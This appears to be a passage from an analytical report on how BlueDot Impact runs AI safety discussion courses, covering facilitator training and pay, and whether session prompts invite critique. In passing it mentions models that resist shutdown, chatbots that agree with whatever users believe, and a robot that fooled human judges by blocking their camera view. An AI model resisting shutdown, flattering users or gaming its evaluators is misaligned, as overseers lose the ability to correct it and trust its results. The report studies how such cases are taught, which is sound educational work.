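BlueDot Impact's course page gives no timetable for the 2026 sessions. BlueDot's facilitator's guide, whose examples come from biosecurity groups, mentions several elements of the 2024 plan, including timers in a shared document, written questions at the start, pairs who explain their research to each other, and a box for reflections at the end. The general approach has probably changed little since 2024, though individual activities may well be different. BlueDot Impact (2026) allows anyone to copy and adapt the discussion documents and facilitator templates from its courses, so a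 student group can run the same activities.

### Where the design breaks down

An unprepared participant does little harm to a think-pair-share, because anyone can vote on a statement, but in teach-swap-explain that person has nothing to teach and their partner has nothing to retell. Jones reported that the activity sometimes went badly because participants had not done the exercise thoroughly. One person BlueDot Impact interviewed disliked it for this reason and because cohort members sometimes researched the same case, which leaves partners with little to teach each other. Facilitators can prevent this overlap by having people divide up the cases a week ahead, and the facilitator's guide now recommends asking unprepared people to reschedule.

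In March 2024 the course website often lost what participants had typed, so some who had prepared arrived without their answers. Staff advised participants to keep a copy elsewhere.

Pairs also work less well when neither person knows the answer. Some participants BlueDot Impact interviewed found breakout rooms less helpful for very technical topics. In its plans for the RLHF and interpretability units, BlueDot tells facilitators to visit the rooms and help, if necessary by putting people in groups of three.

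Other complaints were less serious. The cohort's document grew with every session and became slow by the later weeks. BlueDot decided that a separate document for each session would make the course harder to run, so facilitators split the document when it became too slow. A couple of participants in the June 2024 round found the plans repetitive towards the end. Jones replied that BlueDot reuses think-pair-share and teach-swap-explain because they teach the concepts well, and that he did not plan to change them just for variety.

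Shrinking cohorts caused more disruption. BlueDot aims for no more than eight or nine people in a cohort, but some drop out and others miss weeks. Participants can also move to another cohort, for one session or permanently. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, counted 1,052 requests to switch. Staff had to handle 15 per cent of them by hand. Switching helps busy people keep up, but it means a cohort's membership can change from week to week. One participant in the March round said that only two or three people came to their cohort regularly. A group that small can hardly run teach-swap-explain, because it has at most one pair and only two cases to share.

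When a cohort becomes too small, BlueDot's staff move people into it or disband it and send its members elsewhere. In the March round, Jones and his colleagues partly automated this. They also automated the removal of anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but a bug removed some people who should have stayed. In June 2024, disbanding cohorts split up people who had got to know each other and forced some to change their meeting time, which several participants and facilitators told BlueDot was frustrating. Staff disbanded one cohort with little warning and gave its members and facilitator no chance to carry on, which Jones later called a probable mistake.

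Moving participants to a new cohort restores the group size that the activities need, but they lose the group they knew. Some of the participants BlueDot Impact interviewed enjoyed joining a new cohort, partly because it spent little time on introductions. Others felt less connected to the new group and were more hesitant to offer answers.

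## How facilitators are selected, trained and guided

BlueDot's session plans leave much to the facilitator's judgement, such as when to let a discussion run on, whether someone has summarised a case correctly and how to help a pair that is stuck. Doing this well takes knowledge of AI safety and skill in running a group. Since 2021 the organisers have changed what they look for in facilitators, what they pay them and what they teach them before a course begins.

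### From one workshop to two weeks of training

The 2021 pilot prepared ten people to run later cohorts, but the public round that summer needed 28 facilitators, so at least 18 lacked that preparation. The organisers offered a one-hour workshop in which facilitators discussed good practice and role-played a difficult discussion. They also wrote a guide with advice and prompts for each week.

Few of the 28 facilitators had advanced training in machine learning. The organisers roughly classed 11 at the level of a computer science undergraduate, 13 as having machine learning skills but no doctorate, three as having doctorates and one as a professional. All had read about AI safety before, but not everything on the course. The 15 who answered a survey afterwards had read, on average, 68 per cent of the required texts before the programme started, so they read about a third of the course for the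 first time alongside their participants.

Participants still rated their facilitators at 8.4 out of 10 on average, above the discussions (7.8) and the readings (7.5). Only 83 of the 168 participants answered that survey, and a few cohorts had almost no one left, so people with weaker facilitators may be missing from the average. After those cohorts failed, the organiser planned stricter vetting and better training.

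For the round that began in January 2022, the organisers offered facilitators an optional payment of £800 (about $1,000) so that experts who could not afford to volunteer could take part. They expected a shortage of facilitators with relevant expertise to limit how many participants they could accept.

BlueDot brought in two academics to redesign the training in early 2023. In *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*, Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel describe two 90-minute online sessions, a week apart, each with an hour or two of preparation. They assumed BlueDot's facilitators already knew the subject and needed help with teaching and running groups.

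Saeri and Noetel then adapted the course for people who run effective altruism groups in Australia and New Zealand, and evaluated that version. Participants took turns leading a discussion for about 15 minutes, and then everyone wrote feedback. They also learned a cycle of asking a question, pausing, picking someone to answer, listening, building on the answer and summarising. Seven people completed the final survey. Their confidence had risen by about half a point on a five-point scale, and they typically rated the training "very helpful". Three months later, participants reported that they listened more actively and summarised more often.

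This is weak evidence that the training works, because it comes from seven people's self-reports with no comparison group. Their confidence rose most in managing participants and least in asking questions, which is the skill a facilitator most needs to test an argument. In a group this small, that difference could easily be chance.

Trainee facilitators seem to value practice most. *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide*, written for effective altruism discussion groups, reports that 80 of 82 responses named role-play and the feedback after it as the most valuable part of a training session. Four people complained that the discussion topics were too difficult to improvise on, so some found it hard to practise facilitation without knowing the material.

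In 2024 BlueDot's application form asked would-be facilitators how much of the course content they were "familiar with", hoping to screen out people who knew very little. Jones reports that the question confused everyone he and his colleagues interviewed and did little to help them judge applicants, so BlueDot deleted it. BlueDot tested the skill of teaching fellows, who seem to have led several cohorts each, directly. BlueDot Impact's job advert *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* describes a 30-minute interview in which candidates ran a practice session while the interviewers played the participants.

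By early 2025, BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals required ordinary facilitators to know the curriculum and to have worked in a relevant area, such as machine learning research, public policy or corporate governance. A wider understanding of AI safety, research experience in the field and skill in leading discussions were advantages. Teaching fellows had to be skilled at leading discussions.

New facilitators trained for two weeks before the course. Each week they studied alone for two hours and then joined a two-hour group session with BlueDot's staff. The training covered facilitation skill "rather than AI safety knowledge", so anyone with gaps had to fill them independently. During the course, facilitators could ask for help on a shared Slack channel or at optional check-ins. In the March 2024 round, some told Jones they struggled to keep up with the volume of messages.

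BlueDot paid £1,180 for facilitating one cohort, including the training and four weeks of project meetings. Based on what earlier facilitators had needed to do, it estimated that this came to between £27 and £40 an hour. But its week-by-week breakdown adds up to roughly 60 hours, or about £20 an hour, while even the £27 rate implies only about 44 hours. Meeting lengths were more or less fixed, so facilitators probably spent less time preparing than the breakdown allowed.

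### What BlueDot asks for in 2026

BlueDot now expects facilitators to know much more than before and pays them more than twice as much per discussion. The table compares three sets of terms for facilitating one cohort.

| Period | Subject knowledge required | Pay per discussion | Stated time per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 round | A broad background in machine learning and AI safety, or in AI governance | $125 | 2–3 hours a week |
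| Early 2025 | Familiarity with the curriculum, and past work in a relevant area | £80 | 5 hours |
| 2026 | Knowledge well beyond the curriculum, and direct experience in the field | $250 | 5 hours |

The 2026 terms come from BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, an advert that appeared on a job board in April. Relevant experience can be in research, governance or field-building (bringing people into the field). BlueDot wants people who lead by asking searching questions, and it rules out anyone who prefers lecturing or cannot challenge participants. Facilitators must also be committed to BlueDot's mission and good at spotting talented participants. BlueDot pays another $250 for a session's worth of mentoring because it hopes individual support will help participants start careers in AI safety.

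In this advert, BlueDot offers support to facilitators who want to develop their skills but does not mention any training before the course. It does have a training course, *Facilitator Training*, which is meant to teach the theory and practical skills needed to lead good discussions. Other groups may use its readings, exercises and session plans, but BlueDot will not run the training for them (BlueDot Impact, 2026). BlueDot does not say publicly whether its own new facilitators must complete this training.

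The rules for official local cohorts suggest that BlueDot values knowledge of the field over teaching experience. To run one, a person must either have facilitated for BlueDot before or have "deep existing context" in the field, so a researcher who has never led a discussion could qualify but an experienced teacher who is new to AI safety could not.

### Who counts as an expert

BlueDot Impact promised in mid-2026 that a "domain expert" would facilitate every discussion. The 2026 criteria for facilitators come close to supporting that promise. Earlier criteria did not, although AI Safety Fundamentals was already telling applicants that experts would facilitate their learning. Under the early 2025 criteria, someone who had worked in corporate governance and read the curriculum could meet the subject requirements without having worked on AI safety.

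Those were minimum standards, and BlueDot could choose people who far exceeded them. BlueDot Impact's 2025 job advert *Senior AI Governance Specialist* describes a team of 20 to 30 facilitators that included former senior diplomats and technical leaders from major AI companies. Their experience would help a cohort judge whether a policy could work, but a diplomat may be no better than the participants at judging a machine learning experiment. Participants told only that their facilitator is an "expert" cannot know which kind of judgement the facilitator is qualified to make.

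BlueDot sets a clearer standard for mentors on its separate project course than for facilitators. BlueDot Impact's *Mentor* asks for people who have completed and published several AI safety research or engineering projects. Anyone can check a published project to see whether its author designs experiments well. For facilitators, BlueDot values published writing but also looks for signs such as a strong network and whether other people ask for the applicant's opinions. A network helps a facilitator introduce participants to employers, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a flawed comparison in a paper.

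### Facilitators on other courses

When recruiting facilitators for AI Safety, Ethics and Society, its textbook course, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argues that great facilitators make the difference between an average experience and an outstanding one, and that their number limits how many participants it can take. In 2024 CAIS promised participants an "experienced facilitator" who would help them understand the material and develop their own perspectives, but it did not specify whether the experience was in AI safety or in leading groups.

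University and local groups have fewer specialists to choose from. In *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*, the Christchurch organiser advises others that they do not have to know everything, because they will learn from teaching and can draw on the group's knowledge. His group included computer science students, who could probably correct a mistake about how a model is built. Most of them were new to AI safety, so they were much less likely to notice if he left out the main objection to a safety argument.

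AIS Collab Germany, which runs introductory discussion courses on AI safety, has published an unfinished report on its programme. It had 16 moderators, its term for facilitators, for 12 to 14 groups in winter 2023, and nine moderators for nine groups in summer 2024. Participants rated moderators at about 4.3 out of 5 in winter and 4.1 in summer, but only about 18 of 63 active participants answered the winter survey and eight of 60 the summer one. In both rounds, more than half of the participants were missing sessions by the later weeks, and people who had stopped coming were probably the least likely to respond. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how good the moderators were.

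The organisers still concluded that moderators needed more support, and recommended a mid-course meeting where moderators could share their experiences. For summer 2025, AI Safety Collab (2025), a related programme for local groups, offered facilitator training, a ready-made curriculum and coordination calls.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs online discussion courses on effective altruism. According to its *EA Virtual Program Facilitator Application*, facilitators need at least a good understanding of the material and the ability to guide discussions, and they must attend a training session. CEA also wants facilitators who model the thinking behind effective altruism's principles. This helps newcomers learn that way of reasoning, but someone recruited to demonstrate it may have less practice questioning it.

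### One facilitator's method

In August 2026 Chris Strahle published a guide for new facilitators with BlueDot Impact. He trained as a doctor, worked as a management consultant and now facilitates biosecurity groups. His advice comes from his own sessions, and he offers no measurements showing that his methods work better than others. He recommends that facilitators develop their own style and explain their choices at the first meeting, because participants accept rules more readily when they understand that the rules are meant to help them learn.

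One facilitator sends a reminder two days before each call and asks people to post which optional exercise they have chosen. He skims the session plan before the readings so that he knows what they are for, then copies interesting quotations and open questions into the group's shared document. He also writes his own "correct" answers to the exercises, because he finds it much easier to challenge someone constructively when he has already worked through the problem.

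During the call, Strahle asks people to keep their cameras on and their microphones unmuted so they can respond quickly. They raise a virtual hand to speak, and he calls on them roughly in order but sometimes lets someone who has not yet spoken go first. If a group takes turns well without help, he lets people speak freely. When someone has been talking for a minute or two, he raises his virtual hand to signal that they have two more sentences or 30 seconds. If they carry on, he summarises their point and moves to the next person.

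One facilitator used to let unprepared participants listen in silence. They still disrupted the session and often came unprepared the next time, so he now asks them to move to another session and tell him what kept them from preparing.

When pairs go into breakout rooms, Strahle tells them that he will visit with his microphone muted and that they can ignore him. He quickly checks that every pair has started, then stays longer in the rooms with the most interesting conversations. A facilitator who follows this advice could miss a mistake that a pair is confidently repeating, because that pair may sound less interesting than one having an argument.

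At the end he asks for feedback and posts a link for sending it anonymously. Participants can use the link to tell him things they might not want to say in front of the group, such as that he talks too much or dismisses objections.

Some facilitators in 2021 gave participants more control over the discussion. One method was to have participants read the suggested prompts, write their own for about ten minutes and vote on which to discuss. Another was to have a participant summarise the week's readings and chair the conversation. Either method let a cohort spend its time on a doubt that the organisers had not anticipated.

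### What a facilitator needs to know for critique

Strahle's prepared answers can help a cohort criticise what it has read. In the unit on testing, for example, a facilitator who has worked through the evidence on models that resist being shut down can notice when a participant ignores one of the two explanations and ask what result would rule that explanation out. Someone who reads the answer without that preparation is more likely to accept it because it sounds fluent.

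A prepared answer can also end a discussion too early, if the facilitator keeps asking questions until somebody gives it and then moves on. Strahle puts "correct" in quotation marks and revises his answers after the session, so he clearly expects participants to improve on them. But participants learn that an answer was open to challenge only if he tells them what he changed.

BlueDot Impact publishes sample answers to its exercises, which are useful for new facilitators. Facilitators who rely on them can recognise a matching answer, but they may not be able to tell whether a different one is mistaken or better. This risk is smaller when facilitators have worked out their own answers.

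Criticising an experiment usually takes technical knowledge as well. Suppose a text reports that a new training method made a model refuse more harmful requests. Someone who has run such experiments would ask whether the model also began refusing harmless ones, and whether the researchers tested it on requests unlike those used in training. A facilitator who knows only the curriculum, or a cohort of newcomers, might not think of either question. Any facilitator can learn to ask what a result is being compared with, but judging the answer takes knowledge of what a fair comparison looks like.

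Knowledge of the subject also affects how well a facilitator can enforce a time limit. An objection to a method can easily take more than two minutes, because the speaker has to explain what the researchers did before saying what was wrong with it. A facilitator who cuts in with a summary can convey the objection only if they understood it. Otherwise the group may hear that someone was "sceptical about the results" and have nothing specific to discuss.

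Expertise also has drawbacks. The easiest way for an expert to deal with a participant's doubt is to resolve it, but a five-minute explanation takes up a third of a 15-minute discussion, and participants listen instead of working out the problem themselves. They may also be reluctant to disagree with someone who knows far more than they do. BlueDot bans lecturing to prevent this, but the ban depends on experts being able to hold back an answer, which takes training or practice.

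Neither the 2021 survey nor Saeri and Noetel's evaluation separated the effect of facilitators' knowledge from that of their skill. By the reasoning above, a course that wants participants to practise critique should recruit for knowledge and train for skill, since two weeks is enough time to practise asking questions but far too little to learn machine learning. BlueDot's early 2025 training taught skill, but its entry requirements did not guarantee knowledge. Its 2026 requirements do much more to secure knowledge, but they also include commitment to the mission, which makes it likely that most facilitators accept the central claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic. These facilitators may be well equipped to find fault with a safety technique but have little experience of arguing against that claim.

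Recruiting people with both qualities is also hard at BlueDot's scale, since every thousand participants require 125 groups of eight. Facilitators who lead several groups ease the shortage, and BlueDot pays them less for each additional group because the preparation overlaps.

When nobody in the call can settle a technical question, the facilitator can read the original paper or ask a specialist afterwards and bring the answer to the next meeting, though the daily version of a course leaves little time for that. AI Safety Fundamentals reported that facilitators often learned something new by researching questions they could not answer on the spot.

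## Whether the discussion prompts ask for critique

In an ordinary session, participants mostly answer the questions in the session plan, so the wording of those questions matters, although a facilitator who knows the field can turn almost any question into practice in critique. BlueDot Impact's session plans for its March 2024 alignment course contain the prompts for all seven units of the learning phase, and anyone can sort them by the task they give participants.

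### Five kinds of prompt

The sorting below uses five kinds of prompt, each with an example from the plans:

1. Explain an idea. Participants summarise debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a person judges.
2. Apply an idea to a case. Participants work out how to use RLHF to build an assistant that follows Wikipedia's style guide.
3. State an opinion. Participants vote on whether a policy would reduce the risks from AI.
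4. Act within an assumed scenario. Participants decide what to do when a company is about to release a very powerful AI.
5. Test a claim or method. Participants judge whether evidence or reasoning supports a claim, or say why a method might fail.

The five kinds and the counts are this report's own, not BlueDot's or taken from published research, and another reader could divide the prompts differently. Each bulleted question counts as one prompt, as does each instruction that sets a separate task. A question that appears twice in a unit counts once. A prompt that asks for two things goes under the kind with the higher number, so any prompt with a critical part counts as a test.

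The counts leave out introductions, logistics, reflections on an activity or session, and the general invitation to write down questions about the readings that opens every session. Unit 7 scores zero because participants spend it reviewing each other's project and career plans.

| Unit | Explain | Apply | Opinion | Scenario | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and the years ahead | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
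| 2. What is AI safety? | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3. RLHF | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 4. Scalable oversight | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 5. Mechanistic interpretability | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 6. Technical governance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 7. Contributing to AI alignment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 62 |

About half of the 62 prompts ask participants to explain an idea or apply it. Thirteen (21 per cent) ask them to test something. None of those thirteen is in units 1 and 2, which present the course's case that advanced AI could be dangerous.

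Five of the opinion prompts could count as tests. In units 1, 2 and 6, partners compare their views and look for the reasons behind any difference. These three count as opinion because the partners examine each other's beliefs but don't have to check them against anything. The other two are close to tests. One asks whether any risk in the unit 1 readings seemed realistic, and the other asks which of a pair's own ideas for improving debate is most likely to work. If all five counted as tests, tests would make up 18 of the 62 prompts, or 29 per cent.

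Four of the "explain" prompts ask people to check their own understanding, for example whether they could describe the alignment problem to a friend. Another asks partners which parts of RLHF they are unsure of or disagree about. Leaving out these five would raise the share of tests only to 23 per cent.

The number of prompts is also a rough measure of how much critique happens in a session, because facilitators can add questions and participants can spend the opening discussion on any doubt they have written down. BlueDot replaced these plans for its June 2024 round, so the counts apply to one version of the course.

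### What the critical prompts criticise

The 13 tests are directed at quite different things.

| What participants examine | Number | What the prompts ask |
|---|---|---|
| A safety technique or approach | 5 | Where human feedback works badly; why RLHF might fail without expert judges; what practical problems scalable oversight would meet; why one oversight method might not work; why safeguards at individual companies might not be enough |
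| A policy or governance measure | 3 | Which risks it might reduce or worsen; how a favoured policy could backfire; what its merits and limits are |
| Participants' own ideas | 3 | Whether a partner's explanation of a failure is reasonable; how to test an idea for improving debate; why that idea might not work |
| Evidence | 2 | Whether a live chatbot shows a known failure; whether Anthropic has correctly described a feature inside a model |

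The prompts on techniques give practice in critique. In unit 4, for example, BlueDot Impact tells participants that they will practise critically evaluating approaches to scalable oversight. They have to explain why a method might not work and how much it would help if it did.

These questions also fit the course's view that alignment is hard, since each flaw found in a technique supports that view. Participants can therefore become good at criticising proposed solutions without ever criticising the course's account of the problem. One unit 6 prompt even supplies the conclusion by asking why measures at individual companies "might" be inadequate rather than whether they are.

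Only two prompts have participants work with evidence. In unit 3, they look at ten problems with chatbots, such as inventing facts or agreeing with whatever the user believes, and spend seven minutes trying to reproduce one in a real chatbot. BlueDot's staff had reproduced eight of the ten with ChatGPT 3.5. The exercise is useful because participants see for themselves that these failures can happen, but they learn little from one bad answer about how often a failure happens or what caused it.

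One column of BlueDot's worksheet is headed "Why might RLHF cause this problem?", which presupposes that RLHF is responsible. Models also invent facts without RLHF, so a critical participant would want to compare a model before and after RLHF. The plan does have participants explain their guess at a cause to a partner, who considers whether it is reasonable and whether there are alternatives.

In the other prompt about evidence, from unit 5, participants browse the results of dictionary learning, a method that tries to break a model's internal activity into separate, meaningful features. Anthropic published a page for each feature with its interpretation of the feature and the text that activates it most. Participants spend seven minutes looking for a feature that interests them or one that Anthropic seems to have interpreted wrongly or incompletely. Then the facilitator shows some of their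 choices to the group.

This is the only prompt in the seven units that sends people to the data behind a published claim and suggests that the claim may be wrong. Participants can still answer it by picking an interesting feature and criticising nothing. BlueDot recommends starting with the strongest activations, which is sensible for beginners. But an interpretation is likely to fit those examples best, so a participant looking for mistakes would do better to check the weaker ones too.

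Elsewhere in unit 5, a prompt asks participants to recall the three claims about neural networks in *Zoom In*, the article on circuits. The article calls them speculative, but no prompt asks how strong the evidence for them is. Another prompt asks why it is important to make large AI models more interpretable. BlueDot's later 2024 reading list required an essay that disputes most of the usual answers, and a cohort that had read it could easily have debated whether the goal was important.

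The emphasis on explanation in unit 5 is still reasonable, because the texts are hard, many participants struggled with them, and people cannot judge a claim about superposition (the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons) until they know what it means. These reasons don't justify the same emphasis in units 1 and 2. Their arguments need little technical knowledge, and newcomers can test them against their own experience of companies, governments and software that goes wrong.

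### The role-play in unit 1

All seven scenario prompts belong to the role-play, in which a secretive company called Agentia AI has built an AI more powerful than any before it. The AI can do many remote jobs, and the company could run millions of copies for a fraction of what workers cost. It usually did what people wanted in the company's own tests, but users can still get around its safeguards. The company will release it in 24 hours, and only the cohort knows.

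Participants spend eight minutes alone considering the good and bad effects of the release, what they want to achieve and who could stop it. They then have 12 minutes to agree on a plan. The facilitator then reveals that the cohort warned world leaders, who took the warning seriously but could not act in time. Within hours of the release, North Korea stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it). It threatens to cause serious harm with the model unless the United States helps it expand its nuclear weapons programme. The leaders ask the cohort for advice.

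Every step of the exercise depends on premises that the cohort has no reason to examine. Someone who asked how the insider knew what the AI could do, or what "usually" meant in the company's tests, would be asking good questions but delaying the exercise. The second half even tells a group that chose to do nothing, or to welcome the release, that it raised the alarm and that the leaders agreed with it.

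There is a good case for the role-play. People can work out what they would do in a situation without believing it will happen, as governments do when they plan for unlikely emergencies. The exercise gives practice in setting priorities and predicting how others will respond, and BlueDot tells facilitators to have participants argue for and against each other's ideas. One prompt asks how resilient the world would be to North Korea's threat, so a participant could argue that the danger is smaller than it looks.

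The role-play cannot help anyone decide how likely the scenario is. A cohort that wanted to judge this could keep the story and add five minutes at the end, in which each person names the premise they find least plausible and says what evidence would change their mind. The facilitator would have to make time by shortening the response to the second half.

### The vote in unit 2

In the activity on common arguments, participants vote on six statements:

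- Developers will build transformative AI within 15 years.
- It will work much like today's technology, such as large language models.
- People will refuse to give control to systems they cannot follow.
- Humans and AI systems will end up as rivals for resources.
- Good AIs will defend people against dangerous ones.
- Nobody can align AI with human values without first "solving" moral philosophy.

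Someone who thinks the field exaggerates the danger could vote for the statements on control and on good AIs as reasons to worry less. The facilitator can also add up to two statements from the cohort's own questions. The vote is therefore a sceptic's best opportunity in the first two units to make a case and have a partner take it seriously.

BlueDot Impact's activity doesn't test that case. It starts with a gut vote and ends with tracing each disagreement to the beliefs behind it. For example, two partners might disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive within 15 years because one expects rapid progress on benchmarks to carry over into ordinary work, while the other thinks benchmarks are too unlike ordinary work. Discovering this is useful, and the obvious next step is to ask what evidence would show who is right, but the prompts don't include it. The partners can therefore end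 the session understanding each other very well without having learned more about the question.

In unit 6, BlueDot reuses the format for six policies, including a ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as GPT-4 and a ban on private American organisations training models 100 times larger than GPT-4. Participants again vote on instinct and compare their reasons, but BlueDot also suggests that partners discuss how a policy they both support could backfire.

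The unit 6 question is valuable because it gives people who agree something to criticise. The unit 2 activity works badly when partners have voted the same way, and a version of this question would fix that. For example, two people who both doubt that good AIs will protect us could spend three minutes building the best argument that they will.

### The case studies in unit 2

In the second half of unit 2, participants teach each other their misalignment cases, then retell and classify the ones they heard. The prompt counts as "apply" because its hardest part is using the concepts of outer and inner misalignment on a real example.

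Classifying the cases takes thought, and participants who disagree may discover that the concepts are less clear than they seemed. But the task assumes that every case is one type or the other. In unit 3, BlueDot warns participants that some of the chatbot problems may be neither, and the same warning would help here.

More importantly, the activity does not prompt participants to say what the case is evidence for. These cases matter to AI safety because people use them to support a claim about more powerful systems. The robot that put its hand between the camera and an object is amusing in itself, but it is worrying only if it is evidence of what a far more capable AI would do when people train it on their judgements. A participant can retell the story, classify it correctly and get the teacher's approval without considering whether it is.

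### The same activity, rewritten to test evidence

The activity needs only small changes to test the evidence. Participants still prepare a case and work in pairs, and the timetable stays the same. Before the session, each participant also writes down one claim about advanced AI that people use the case to support, and finds out how the researchers set up and observed the system. The pairs then work from four questions:

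1. What claim is the case supposed to support?
2. What exactly did the researchers observe, and under what conditions?
3. What else could explain the same behaviour?
4. What result would have counted against the claim?

| Step | BlueDot's version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | Describe the case and classify the failure | Do the same, then write down a claim the case supports and how the researchers set it up |
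| In pairs, seven minutes each way | The teacher explains the case until the learner can retell it | The teacher explains the case in about three minutes, and the learner uses the rest to ask the four questions |
| Whole group | The learner retells and classifies the case, and the teacher says whether the summary is accurate | The learner gives the strongest reason to doubt the claim, the teacher replies, and the group agrees on the most the case can support |

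In BlueDot's version of the robot example, a learner can answer correctly and completely by retelling the story and classifying it as outer misalignment, because the developers rewarded a behaviour other than the one they wanted.

In the rewritten version, the teacher might offer the claim that an advanced AI trained on human approval will learn to deceive people. The learner asks what the researchers saw and finds out that the human judges had one view of the scene and the robot found a position that fooled them. The learner then considers another explanation, that the robot may have had no idea anyone was watching and simply repeated the movements that earned good marks, without setting out to deceive.

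For the last question, the learner might suggest giving the judges a second camera. If the trick disappeared and nothing replaced it, better observation might be enough to prevent this kind of failure. If more capable systems kept finding new tricks as observation improved, the claim about advanced AI would be much stronger. The group would probably conclude from the case that training on people's judgements can reward looking successful over being successful. The case gives some reason to worry about more capable systems but does not show that they would deceive anyone deliberately.

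In BlueDot's version, a participant with a good memory and a clear explanation from their partner can do everything required. In the rewritten version, participants have to separate what happened from what people infer from it, and the teacher has to defend the case as well as describe it. Nobody has to give up a belief that AI is dangerous, and some will find that their case is better evidence than they expected.

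With these changes, the group would have time for about two cases instead of up to four, and participants would get less practice recalling what they had learned, the part of the activity best supported by research. Preparation would take longer because short summaries of these cases often leave out the set-up. The facilitator would also need to know the original research well enough to correct a plausible but mistaken alternative explanation. No course has published a trial of a version like this, so it is unclear whether newcomers could do it well in their second week of reading.

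### Research on discussion and critical thinking

Education research gives some reason to think that the wording of prompts matters, because talking about a text does not automatically teach people to criticise it. In *Examining the Effects of Classroom Discussion on Students' Comprehension of Text* (2009), Karen Murphy and colleagues combined the results of many studies of organised classroom discussion. Several approaches got students to talk more and improved their understanding of the text, but few improved critical thinking and reasoning. They also found that getting students to talk more did not by itself reliably improve comprehension.

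Most of those students were children in the later years of primary school, so the result may not carry over to adults who have chosen to study AI safety. Adults may already know how to weigh an argument and need only the opportunity. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a discussion by how lively it is or how evenly people share the time. BlueDot's paired activities give quiet participants much more chance to speak, but what they learn from speaking probably depends on what they are asked to say.

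In *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (2015), Philip Abrami and colleagues combined the results of experiments that used standardised tests to measure critical thinking. They found that teaching improved it modestly on average, and that dialogue, work on realistic problems and mentoring all helped.

A facilitated course already has dialogue and real case studies, and the 2024 course also had a project phase with a facilitator's support. These are the right elements for teaching critical thinking, but the standardised tests in those experiments measured general reasoning skills. The results show that people can learn to think critically through teaching that includes discussion, but not that a participant who has explained inner misalignment to a partner will notice a weak comparison in a paper on AI.

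### Before and after the 2024 plans

Ngo's curriculum for the January 2022 round included discussion prompts and notes on the readings for each week. In his introduction to week 1, he told participants to explore what people mean by AGI and the limits of current understanding, which invites them to question the idea on which the course is based. In his introduction to week 3, he asked how misaligned AGIs might cause catastrophes and how people might stop them, which requires participants to assume that such systems could exist.

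For the week on learning from humans, Ngo told participants in advance that each technique improves on standard reinforcement learning in some ways but has weaknesses that stop it from solving the whole problem. Two years later, BlueDot's prompts on RLHF also encouraged participants to find fault with techniques. Both courses probably took this approach partly because researchers in the field often publish flaws in each other's methods, so course designers have plenty of material on those flaws and far less on whether the problem is real.

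The wording has become more open since 2024 in at least one place. BlueDot Impact's 2026 unit on training safer models is headed "Can we train AI to be safe?", which a participant can answer yes, no or only partly. In 2024 the equivalent question was what people need to do and why it is difficult. The 2026 heading "How does AI think?" is less open because it assumes that AI systems think, which some critics of the field deny. Headings are weaker evidence than prompts, however, because a facilitator may ask something quite different under them.

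The discussion documents that Strahle describes in his guide for BlueDot Impact open with the sections "What did you learn?" and "Your open questions". Facilitators encourage participants to fill these in during the days before the call and to begin by commenting on each other's entries. A participant can use the second section to dispute the readings, and the others can reply before the session, which leaves more time for a difficult objection. But the first section covers only what people learned, and someone in a hurry may fill in both with points they did not understand. A third section on which claim in the readings had the weakest support would take the cohort very little time.

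### Assigned positions at Context Week

In 2026, BlueDot Impact tried a format with more room for critique. *Context Week* (2026) describes a residential event for 24 people, some exploring AI safety and some already working in it, held from 31 August to 3 September at Lighthaven in Berkeley, California. On its blog, BlueDot presented the week as an experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute.

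Participants read primary sources on what AI can do and the risks it poses, discussed them in small groups and debated positions that the organisers assigned. They also wrote about futures they would like to see, compared strategies for responding to advanced AI and discussed organisations that work on safety. They drafted memos on their career options, got feedback on their plans and talked individually with facilitators, practitioners and each other.

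Reading primary sources lets people check what researchers did, which is often impossible from a summary. Assigning positions helps when nearly everyone in a cohort shares a view. In such a group, nobody may want to argue against that view, and anyone who does may worry about seeming hostile or ignorant. When the organisers assign the sides, someone has to make the opposing case and can do so without being judged for it. People who argue for a view they reject also have to find the best evidence for it, and may learn that the evidence is stronger than they thought.

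How much a debate helps depends on the motion. If one side argues that governments should slow AI development and the other that they should speed up safety research, both can assume that advanced AI is dangerous without defending that assumption. A motion that current evidence does not justify predictions of catastrophe would make participants debate the central claim. BlueDot does not say which positions it assigned.

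Debates have a weakness too, since they reward winning, and a skilled speaker can make a poor argument sound good. A facilitator can reduce this problem by asking everyone afterwards which of the other side's evidence was hardest to answer. BlueDot's account of the week lists what participants did but includes no measure of what they learned. Without a comparison group, a group of 24 that mixed newcomers with professionals would also be too small and varied to show much about the method.

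The experiment has ended, though BlueDot still accepts expressions of interest. Its online courses could include the debates without the residential week. A cohort of eight could split into four pairs, with partners arguing opposite sides of one of the unit 2 statements during the ten minutes they now spend comparing their votes.

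## Pressures to agree with the readings, and what works against them

Even with good discussion prompts, participants may agree with the readings without examining them. The organisers hope participants will come to care about the danger, many applicants already do, and agreeing may seem like a way to get a job. People also tend to move towards the view of the group they are talking to.

### What the organisers hope for

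BlueDot Impact wants its courses to bring people into AI safety work as well as teach them about it. Two months after launching *AGI Strategy*, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said the number must reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. A course that left most participants unconcerned would do little to help reach that number.

In his review of the June 2024 round, Jones judged the course by whether participants gained motivation, skills and context (knowledge of the field). He thought BlueDot was doing an okay but not excellent job on motivation. Participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought people should want to work on. Staff had tried to correct the second problem by steering participants' projects, and Jones planned to make the point clearer in unit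 2 of the next round.

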